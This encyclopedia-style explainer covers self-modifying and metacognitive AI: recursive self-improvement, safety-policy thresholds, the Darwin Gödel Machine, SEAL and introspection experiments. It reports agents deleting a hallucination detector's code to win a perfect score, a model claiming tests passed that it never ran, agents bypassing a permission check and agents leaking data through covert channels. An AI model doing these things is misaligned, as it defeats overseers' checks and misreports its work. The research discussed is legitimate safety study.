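# Self-modifying and meta-cognitive AI systems: why safety policy gives them a threshold of their own

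## What are self-modifying and meta-cognitive AI systems?

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to its own memory, instructions, tools, code, or the numbers that store what it has learned. A metacognitive AI system monitors and steers its own reasoning, for instance by estimating how likely an answer is to be right before giving it. A system can have either property without the other. Both are relevant to the rules that AI developers and lawmakers have begun to write for when AI systems become good at producing better AI systems.

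### The layers that can change

Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that produces text by using billions of numbers, called weights, to process its input. Training sets the weights by having the model repeatedly predict a word or attempt a task. A scoring rule measures how well it did, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the score. The developer normally freezes the weights once training ends, so by default a conversation does not change the model.

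To have a frozen model do longer tasks, engineers wrap it in a scaffold (often called a "harness"), which is software that gives the model instructions, tools and a memory, and runs it in a loop until the job is done. The model and scaffold together make an agent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, describe the scaffold as the most concrete place for an AI system to rewrite itself, because people can read and edit it from outside and the agent can edit it too. An agent that rewrites itself needs no special part. According to *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), a self-evolving agent differs from a static one only in which of its internal states it may change based on its own experience.

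*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three steps in any such change: generating candidate changes, selecting among them, and committing the selected change to the system that runs from then on. One program can do all three, or a program can propose changes and a person can accept them. The table orders the kinds of change by what they alter and gives a typical arrangement for each, though exceptions are common.

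| What changes | Who proposes the change | Who accepts it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory | The agent, as it works | Usually the agent | Until something overwrites or deletes the entry |
| Tools and scaffold code | The agent, or a second agent that works on the first | A test suite or benchmark, sometimes a human reviewer | Until the next revision |
| Weights | A training run, often on data that the model produced | An automatic score, then usually the developer | One session, if the update happens during use; otherwise as long as that version runs |
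| Training procedure | Researchers, increasingly with AI help | Experimental results and the developer | In every model that the procedure goes on to produce |
| Successor model | Human staff and AI systems together | The developer, at release | Indefinitely, in a new system; the old one stays as it was |

A change in one row of the table can lead to a change in another. Gong and colleagues describe two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses the trick without saving it. The other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score for the job, and uses the skill again in later work. If someone then trains a model on records of that work, the shortcut may pass into the weights. It would then have moved from a file to the weights, two rows down the table, without anyone having to decide that agents should bypass permissions.

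Systems differ in how they accept a change. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) mentions AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites the scaffold of an inner research agent and keeps the revisions that hold up on held-out benchmarks. *CARE* (2026), a system for customer-service agents, automatically reviews past cases, traces errors and trains the model, but the new version must pass evaluation and deployment gates before it goes into production. Chen, Wang and Qu call this second pattern "human-on-the-loop" and place nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed in it. Loops that close without any human review are rare in their survey. They caution, however, that outsiders know what the leading AI companies do internally only through what those companies publish.

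Changing the training procedure differs from changing a memory file because it affects how later changes are made. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes the *improver*, which proposes changes, from the *evaluator*, which decides what counts as better. Tampering with the evaluator can cause errors that go unnoticed, and even an unchanged evaluator can mislead. The paper cites a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's outputs while accuracy on a hidden test stayed flat. Similarly, the main distinction in Chen, Wang and Qu is between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, and open-ended self-improvement, which may also rewrite the standard.

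A system that builds a successor model does not itself change. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on a near future in which each version of Claude could build the next without human involvement. Each new version would be a separate and presumably better model.

### Four things under one name

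Writers often conflate self-modification, self-directed learning, automated AI research and development (automated AI R&D) and recursive self-improvement. In self-directed learning, a system chooses its own data, tasks or training signal. In automated AI R&D, AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each improved system is better at making the next improvement. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), for example, introduces models that keep learning after release and gives "recursive self-improvement" as the technical name for that.

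The second coding agent above modified itself when it saved the trick, but self-modification can occur without any of the other three. If users choose the agent's jobs and an outside program scores them, the agent doesn't direct its own learning. If the jobs are repairs to payroll software, it isn't doing AI research. And if the new skill makes it faster at repairs but no better at inventing further skills, the improvement isn't recursive. If the same model instead wrote training code for an AI company and had its memory wiped after every job, it would be doing automated AI R&D without self-modification. That process would be recursive only if the resulting model were better at writing training code.

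It is hard to establish that a system has improved its own improvement procedure, and researchers seldom do so. Chen, Zhu and Zheng read 114 studies in full, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Twenty-six claimed to have produced a better improvement procedure. The direct check, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a swap test, gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and budget, then compares the successors they produce. Of the 26 studies, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four compared the two improvers from identical starting points at a matched budget. A higher final score is not enough evidence, because a loop with a fixed improver can keep raising scores for many rounds. The other loops may also improve their improvers, but the word "recursive" in a paper's title is weak evidence that its system does.

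Some of the confusion comes from disagreement about what counts as self-improvement. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press story of September 2026, reports that some AI companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that improves models fully autonomously. By the looser definition, self-improvement is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the reporters that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, was describing the stricter definition, in which a system designs its next version, that version designs another, and the pace rises as AI takes over more of the work, because AI operates much faster than people do.

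*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a position between these. It holds that people, AI agents, automatic evaluators and computing hardware can together form a recursive loop, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. More AI participation alone does not show that this is happening. The paper reserves the term *autonomous* recursive self-improvement for cases in which AI systems do much of the work with limited human direction, and it asks anyone who uses the term to specify where humans remain involved. This seems the most useful of the three readings because it leaves the amount of human involvement to be measured, while the other two settle it by definition.

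*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states in a footnote that "self" is a purely structural term, meaning that the process refers back to itself, and that "auto-improvement" would do as well. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the critic Eryk Salvaggio asks what exactly the self is, and suggests that where people draw the boundary around a system affects what they think it can do. His objection is reasonable, because building a successor is not self-improvement at all if the system is one set of weights, whereas if the system is a whole company, including its staff, self-improvement begins to look like a firm getting better at making its product. The structural definition still works, but only if whoever uses it also specifies which structure they mean.

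### Metacognition without the mystery

In AI research, a functional definition of metacognition is enough: a system has metacognition to the extent that it generates information about its own processing or situation and uses that information to change what it does next. The information might be that an answer is probably wrong, that a needed fact is missing, or that the current task looks like a test. In people, metacognition comes with conscious experience, but this definition leaves open whether an AI system with metacognition has any.

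A model's knowledge of what it knows can be tested. If the model attaches 70 percent confidence to a large batch of answers, about 70 percent of them should be right, and the closer the match, the better that knowledge is. Steering their own reasoning is a further skill, and models are less reliable at it. Chen, Wang and Qu recount an influential result that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and can make their answers worse by trying. Later work in their survey narrows this finding. Unaided models have some success when they review explicit, checkable constraints, but much less with open-ended reasoning.

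In practice, a system can be self-modifying or meta-cognitive without being both. A frozen model can judge its own confidence well but forget everything when the session closes, and an agent can append every transcript to its memory without judging what is worth keeping. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the two properties are nonetheless linked in the most advanced cases, because self-improvement depends on self-reference. It tries to identify the formal capacity a system needs for its improvements to compound rather than degenerate.

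### From Good's argument to written thresholds

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the founding argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

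The word "unquestionably" is open to doubt. Even if a machine could design a better one, the improvement might be small, and the gains might shrink from one round to the next. Good called his paper speculative and offered no blueprint. His argument is about machines that design other machines, and it doesn't require a machine to edit itself. The idea of a self-editing machine took shape later, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* recounts. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "seed AI" whose improvements expand its capacity to improve, and Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial.

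Company policy took up the subject much later, through safety frameworks, which are published policies that commit a developer to tests and safeguards for severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces these frameworks to 2023, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea. The first company piloted one that September. Sixteen companies promised to do the same at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025.

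Most of them centre on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, that triggers stated safeguards or decisions when a model reaches it. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do these things should not deploy the model or even keep it.

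No one can run an experiment that would settle whether a model has the dangerous ability, so evaluators mostly set easier tasks. A model that fails these tasks is probably still some way from having the ability, but one that passes may or may not have it. A framework can therefore leave a buffer by requiring safeguards once a model appears to be near the threshold. This approach appeals partly for political reasons, because someone who expects the ability next year and someone who expects it never to arrive can sign the same conditional promise. The sceptic expects to do little beyond running the tests.

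Developers who applied this scheme to AI that improves AI mostly chose to measure a model's contribution to research. METR lists twelve frameworks, and the six from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the smaller developer Magic cover automated AI R&D in some form. OpenAI calls its category "AI Self-improvement", yet the lower of its two levels concerns how much a model helps OpenAI's human researchers. Metacognition has a minor place, chiefly in an illustrative Google DeepMind level that concerns a model's awareness of its situation and its ability to evade oversight. In the passages that METR quotes, no company sets a threshold at a system's ability to change its own memory, code or weights. An agent that rewrites its own skills every night can therefore stay below all six research thresholds, and a model that changes nothing in itself could cross one by doing a researcher's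 job.

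## What can systems that change themselves do now?

Researchers have built working systems that rewrite their own code, write their own training data, or improve the software that trains models. The best-documented systems greatly improve their scores on tasks that a program can grade. People still choose the goal, the test and the computing budget. It's less clear how long the gains last. Agents that initially refused harmful requests have often stopped refusing them as their memory, workflow or weights changed.

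### An agent that rewrites its own code

For real software, nobody can produce the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with benchmark tests. Their system is a coding agent whose own code is a small software project, so improving the agent is a coding task. The first agent had a frozen language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of reported bugs in open-source Python projects. The agent's fixes must pass tests it can't see.

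One round of the loop goes like this:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first holds only the original. It draws one at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. **Propose.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer.
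3. **Rewrite.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child agent.
4. **Test.** The child tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and if it then solves over 40 percent and ranks in the archive's top two, it gets another 140.
5. **Keep or discard.** Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent. The system drops the rest and starts again.

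In the first step, an agent's odds depend on its weight, *s* × 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is its number of working offspring and *s* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) rises steeply with its score *a*. An agent that solves half its tasks and has one working child has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A childless agent that solves 40 percent has a weight of 0.27, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen. Every agent without a perfect score has some chance. Giving weaker agents a chance helped. The ancestors of the best final agent include two that scored below their own parents, and a version that always built on the current best agent reached only 39.7 percent.

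The full system's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent in 80 rounds. The best reproducible open-source agent that people had built around the same model scored 51.0 percent on the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the system's score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements were ordinary engineering. One child agent replaced the tool that overwrote whole files with one that swaps a single passage of text, and later agents made several attempts at a task and used a model to pick the best.

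Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting, and it reached 39.0 percent. So about 19 of the 30 points came from a fixed improver trying many things, and letting the improver change added about 11. There is some independent evidence that the improver got better, since 51 percent of its children could still edit code, against 33 percent with the fixed one. But the full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the comparison cost about $10,000. Settling how much of the gain came from self-improvement would require a test with matched budgets.

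The evidence that the improvements carry over to other models is also mixed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5 percent, against 19.0 percent for the original agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot beat the original by only just over one percentage point with either of two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues interpret both results as evidence of general improvement, but the Polyglot figures hardly support that.

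Before the run, people fixed the language model, the test, the instructions to o1, the number of rounds, and the rules for keeping and choosing agents. With the fixed improver, gains tapered off early. The full system was still finding better agents late in the run, and the researchers leave open whether a longer run would have produced further gains.

### The successors

Much of the later work loosens one of those fixed choices. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the system picks a parent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that it uses a measure of how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs, because the aim is to find agents that lead to good agents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) mentions a proof that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of this measure would be enough to imitate the original Gödel machine. A real system can only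 estimate the measure from the descendants it has already produced.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) changes the proposal step instead. Its agents base each rewrite on comparisons across tasks and family lines, whereas earlier systems usually worked from one failed attempt. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which leaves the coding agent unchanged and improves the exploration strategy, using simulations built from records of past discoveries. Live-SWE-Agent has no separate rounds of evolution and alters its own tools while working on a task.

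Scores have gone up. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7 percent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on a 60-task selection from SWE-bench Verified, and 78.3 percent for a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues. The rise from 50 to 78 percent does not by itself show progress in self-improvement, because the systems use different language models, and a newer model can score higher inside the same scaffold. The gain over an unmodified agent with the same model would be a more useful measure. The selection is also small enough that each task changes a score by 1.7 points.

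### A model that writes its own training data

None of these agents changes the weights of its language model. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a system that does. It is rather like a student who learns better from her own notes than from the textbook, and who also gets better at taking notes.

SEAL has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it, called a self-edit. A short training run on the self-edit changes the model's weights, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. It samples several for each passage, applies each one separately, and gives a reward of 1 to the one that helped most and 0 to the others. The model then trains on the rewarded self-edits so that it writes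 more like them.

The model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly before any update and 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone. Adding notes it wrote before any outer-loop training raised the score to 39.7 percent, and two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 47.0 percent. Notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3 percent. The outer loop helped less when the model had to learn more at once. With 200 passages, SEAL scored 43.8 percent, compared with 41.0 percent for notes written without outer-loop training, so the outer loop's gain fell from 7.3 points to 2.8.

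A second experiment used visual reasoning puzzles from the ARC benchmark. In each self-edit, the model chose from ready-made ways to vary the examples and picked settings such as the learning rate. SEAL's choices led to a correct answer in 72.5 percent of attempts, up from 20 percent before the outer loop. The test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings. With settings that people had worked out by hand, the model solved all eight.

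SEAL also forgets. Zweiger and colleagues gave it a series of passages, updated its weights after each one, and retested it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the older passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. The reward didn't penalise forgetting, and the system didn't check edits for damage before applying them. *STABLE* (2025) adds such a check to SEAL's loop. The model still proposes the edits, but a gate tests each one and rejects or scales down those that would overwrite too much.

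People supplied SEAL's passages, the questions and answers, and the training method. Gains shrank after the second round. Each reward is also slow to compute, because the system has to retrain and test a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round of 50 passages with five edits each would take two to three hours if the updates ran one after another. The need for ready-made questions limits SEAL more, since most text comes without any. Zweiger and colleagues suggest letting the model write its own questions as well, which would remove that limit but would also let the model write the test it is graded on.

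### Improving the software that trains models

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can work on other programs without changing itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* summarises it as a combination of model-written code, automatic evaluation and evolutionary search. The model writes variants of a program, the evaluator runs and scores them, and the search produces further variants from promising ones. The program can be almost anything with a measurable result, including part of the software that trains language models.

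In that case the benefit goes to whichever model the developer trains next. If that model then replaces the one inside AlphaEvolve, the system has helped to improve itself, but only through a training run and a decision by staff. Gong and colleagues therefore count such work as a change to the improvement process only when it alters the procedures that govern later updates. People choose the program and write the evaluator, which restricts the method to problems where software can rank answers by quality. Gains on any one program must also run out, because the hardware limits how fast code can run. Further gains depend on someone finding another part of the process to speed up, and speeding up a training program falls short of speeding up a whole research department.

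### An agent that switched off the alarm

All these loops keep what scores well, which is a problem when a change can raise the score without accomplishing the task. Zhang and colleagues found a clear case when they tried to use the Darwin Gödel Machine to repair a fault in a language model. Given a very long log, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

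To catch this, the researchers had the agent's code record a special marker each time a tool really ran. If a marker turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks, told the agents not to change the markers, and ran the loop for 150 rounds. One agent reached 1.67 with partial but real fixes, such as deleting invented results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two rewrites in its lineage by removing the code that recorded the markers. The detector then found no markers in the text and counted no imitations, although the fault remained.

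Disabling the detector was a short route to a high score, and the loop could not distinguish it from a repair. That is enough to explain the behavior without any intention to deceive. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, which did not prevent gaming, though they report that it was more frequent when the code was visible. The archive exposed the trick because it preserves every change to the code for a person to read. Reading the changes works well for a line of agents two rewrites long, but less well as lines grow and the code gets harder to follow.

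The main coding runs look better. In those runs, o1 received the hidden tests when it proposed improvements, so it could have written the answers into an agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this. They also ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit.

### Safe behaviour that nobody was scoring

Agents can also become less safe when there is no test to game. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that lost safe behaviour as they got better at ordinary work. They call this misevolution, and they looked for it in memory, workflow, weights and tools.

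The researchers tested memory with SE-Agent, a coding agent built on a large Qwen model. It worked through three rounds of SWE-bench repairs and recorded strategies. They then asked the model for harmful code, with and without those notes in its context. To test workflow, they had a program called AFlow spend 20 rounds searching for a better arrangement of model calls on a coding benchmark, and made the same kind of harmful requests before and after the search. The last column of the table shows the effect of a simple fix, which was to add an instruction to treat memories as references rather than rules, or to pay attention to safety when combining answers.

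| Agent and measure | Before | After changes | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent (memory): requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent (memory): attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow (workflow): requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow (workflow): attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory result is more striking because the notes came from routine software repair and no attacker had planted anything in them. It is also easier to reverse because the weights never changed. SE-Agent with an empty memory is the same agent that refused 99.4 percent of requests, so deleting the notes should undo the damage, unless someone has since trained a model on the agent's work or turned the notes into tools.

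AFlow's winning workflow had a risk that was not obvious from its design. It produced three answers independently and then combined them, and the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request can be the most dangerous. In one case it selected code that really communicated with an attacker's server over a mock-up that only printed text. However, the starting agent was already refusing barely a third of the harmful requests.

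Models that updated their weights through Absolute-Zero, a method by which a model sets itself coding problems and trains on solving them, gradually became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Some extra safety training raised one such model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its level before Absolute-Zero training. Changes in memory could make an agent unsafe much more abruptly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 it was giving refunds to please customers, so a safety test at round 50 would have been a poor guide to its behavior ten rounds later.

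The same work also tested leading models in 40 scenarios about sales, service, medicine and finance. Models with a stored history chose actions that harmed users or their employer more than 60 percent of the time, and never did so without the history. In one case, a medical agent reassured a gunshot victim and recommended deep breathing. These results need more caution because the researchers wrote the histories themselves. The experiment shows that a misleading memory can cause an agent to act harmfully, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary use produces such a memory.

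In the tool experiments, agents built a tool for a harmless task and then met a riskier task where they could reuse it. Across eight models, 65.5 percent of these second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool was flawed or because the agent applied it without the necessary checks. Here too, the figure alone doesn't show how many would have ended unsafely had the agent started from scratch. When Shao and colleagues offered agents public software with malicious code hidden inside, the best model refused 7.3 percent of it. With an instruction to first assess the software's safety, that rose to 69.0 percent, so much of the failure came from not checking. A frozen agent can fail in the same way, but an agent that stores the tool can go on using it in later jobs. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

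### Separating the effect of change from ordinary failure

An AI system can behave badly without having changed, so bad behaviour in a self-modifying agent isn't by itself evidence against self-modification. Gong and colleagues make this point in a September 2026 literature survey, which reports no experiments of its own. They count a failure as a product of self-improvement only if it lasts into later versions, affects which updates come next, or spreads to other systems. Much of the work they review shows failures that could build up in these ways, but doesn't show that they do.

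The survey describes six overlapping forms that such failures can take. An agent's priorities can drift, its errors can compound, and false or malicious information can get into its stored experience. Safety constraints can wear away while performance improves, which fits SE-Agent. The process that selects updates can become distorted, which fits the deleted markers. Successors can inherit unsafe habits through shared skills or training data. Even agents with fixed weights can pick up bad habits from one another. In one experiment cited in the survey, repeated feedback on a task led agents to develop covert channels and leak confidential information, despite explicit restrictions and monitoring of their messages.

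Gong and colleagues propose establishing that change is the cause by running two copies of a system from the same starting point, with one kind of update switched off in one copy. If the same outside evaluator judges both, the average difference in risk between them is the effect of that kind of update. The SE-Agent experiment comes close to this, because the model and the requests stayed the same and only the notes differed. In a more demanding test of whether harm outlasts its source, researchers would give a system misleading material, let it adapt, remove the material and measure what harm remains. They would then repair the system and let it continue adapting, to see whether the problem returns.

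Their framework can also separate the risk in the proposed updates from the risk added by selecting among them. Suppose that a system proposes two equally likely updates, one leading to harmful actions 10 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. The average risk of the proposals is 20 percent. If the selection process always accepts the riskier update because it scores better on the task, the risk rises to 30 percent, so selection has added 10 percentage points. Anyone who keeps the rejected updates and tests them under the same conditions as the accepted ones can do this calculation for a real system. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive alone wouldn't be enough, because it leaves out failed child agents.

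The survey recommends that whatever proposes a lasting update should not be able to approve it, and that changes to the evaluator should need approval from an authority that the update can't alter. It also recommends that developers record where each update came from and what they later built on it. Without that record, a developer can delete an unsafe skill and see the safety score return to its earlier level while other skills and models derived from it still behave unsafely.

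## What does a system's knowledge of itself add to the risk?

The agents in the previous section changed themselves without knowing much about how they worked. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, relied on a separate model to diagnose its failures. An agent that could observe its own processing might choose better changes, and it might also notice when people are testing it. Experiments so far provide little evidence that it would choose better changes, and more that it would notice tests.

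### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can simulate itself. They start from the work of the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. Most machines make things simpler than themselves, but von Neumann thought that a machine above some critical size could build others at least as complex as itself.

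His design has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller that runs the two in order. The blueprint describes all three parts. The constructor uses one copy to build a new machine, and the controller attaches another copy so the new machine can repeat the process. Because the system both follows the blueprint and copies it, the blueprint doesn't need to contain an endless series of smaller blueprints.

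Software doesn't have to assemble physical parts, so Zhang, Yuan and Zhang replace the constructor with a simulator. They define introspection as a program's ability to simulate its own source code for up to *T* steps. Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, shows that such programs exist. For any procedure *f* that turns one program into another and always finishes, the theorem guarantees that some program *e* computes the same thing as *f*(*e*). If *f* means "simulate this program for *T* steps", then running *e* amounts to simulating *e*. The limit on steps is necessary because some programs never stop, and *f* has to finish.

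To extend self-simulation to self-improvement, they add an evaluator *V*, which scores the simulated run, and a modifier *M*, which rewrites the code based on the score. The procedure becomes *f*(*x*) = *M*(*V*(simulate *x* for *T* steps)), and the theorem now yields a program that simulates, scores and rewrites itself. Its output is a new program, which runs next and can do the same.

According to the introspection threshold conjecture, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts out with this architecture. The architecture isn't sufficient, because a system that had it could still get worse, for instance if its evaluator rewarded the wrong thing.

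Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove a narrower claim, that a finite, self-contained program able to deliberately turn itself into any other program must contain a description of itself and a means of reading that description. This result is hard to apply to real AI systems, because agents in use today aren't self-contained, and an agent can improve a great deal without being able to become every possible program. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving without any access to its model's weights. A model that helps write its successor's training code can read that code in a file and improve it without any insight into its own weights.

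Zhang, Yuan and Zhang rightly point out that such systems still depend on benchmarks that people wrote, and that most self-improvement loops soon level off. But the levelling off may have other causes, including the damage done to models by training on too much AI-generated text. They accept that this would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. Their conjecture therefore has little bearing on loops that combine people, several models and outside tests.

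Even if the conjecture is wrong, the proofs show that a program with this architecture can reach any source code, including code without its safety constraints, through a series of working rewrites. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that safeguards should be under human control, outside anything the program can write to. Gong and colleagues give similar advice based on their review of how existing agents fail.

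By this standard, current models have only what Zhang, Yuan and Zhang call quasi-introspection. A language model can't read its own weights, which are far too large to fit into the text it can process at once. It can reason by writing text and reading it back, but the text doesn't describe how the weights produced it. When a model's output expresses uncertainty, it may only be repeating how people talk about being unsure.

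### Telling introspection from imitation

Models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can produce convincing self-descriptions without observing themselves. One test of self-observation is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe two studies that disagree. Binder and colleagues found such an advantage. Song and colleagues, who tested 21 models on a different task, found no sign that models have special access to themselves and attributed the apparent advantage to general similarity between models.

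Lindsey (2026) took a more direct approach in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025. The experiments changed a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and checked whether its self-reports changed to match. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added that pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to detect the injection, name the concept, and report the injection before mentioning the word. Otherwise, it could have worked out the answer from its own output.

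With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic's production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions more often, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain its successes. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Opus 4.1 also did much worse when it wasn't told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

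In another experiment, Lindsey forced models to reply with an out-of-place word and then asked whether they had meant to say it. They usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the word's concept into the activations from before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for choosing it. So the model draws on its earlier internal state when it answers, but its explanation can still be made up.

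In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that the injection test reaches the model's internal state, but they question what the model is detecting. In Lindsey's trials, "something altered my activations" was true exactly when "something here is unusual" was true. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported an injection anyway, even when instructed to tell the two apart. A simple detector of unusually large activations could pass the original test without any representation of the model's own thoughts. The result may not carry over to Claude, which outsiders can't test this way because they can't inject patterns into it.

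Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words did at least as well as the models, so the models could have succeeded without introspection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) give another reason for caution in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen and Llama models, which detected many of the injections but named the right concept only some of the time. This is consistent with a mechanism that detects that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

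*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, detects disturbances injected into its internal activity. If this mechanism is an alarm, it is a fairly sophisticated one. Some components respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later components that would otherwise make the model answer "no" when asked whether it detects one. Before its training as an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection about as often without one as with one. In OLMo, another open model, the ability first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

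Macar and colleagues also found that models can detect more than they normally report. When they removed an internal direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. In their explanation, training a model to deny having thoughts also discourages it from reporting an injection. A low score under default settings is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. None of this refutes Singh and colleagues, because a mechanism that responds to many kinds of disturbance could still be detecting anything unusual.

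### How much of itself a model can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for the part of a model's processing that the model can put into words. For each word, a tool called the Jacobian lens finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. Averaging over 1,000 prompts separates what makes the model more likely to say "rugby" in general from what makes it more likely to do so in one particular sentence.

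When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer. Replacing the soccer direction with the rugby one made the model answer "rugby". This result alone proves little, because they built the lens from effects on what the model says. So they took the whole activation pattern for a concept, found without the lens, and split it into a part the lens could describe and a remainder.

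The part of the pattern that the lens could describe accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. But swapping that part put the new answer among the model's five most likely outputs in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5 percent. When Gurnee and colleagues also stopped the concept from re-entering the reportable part, swapping the rest no longer had an effect.

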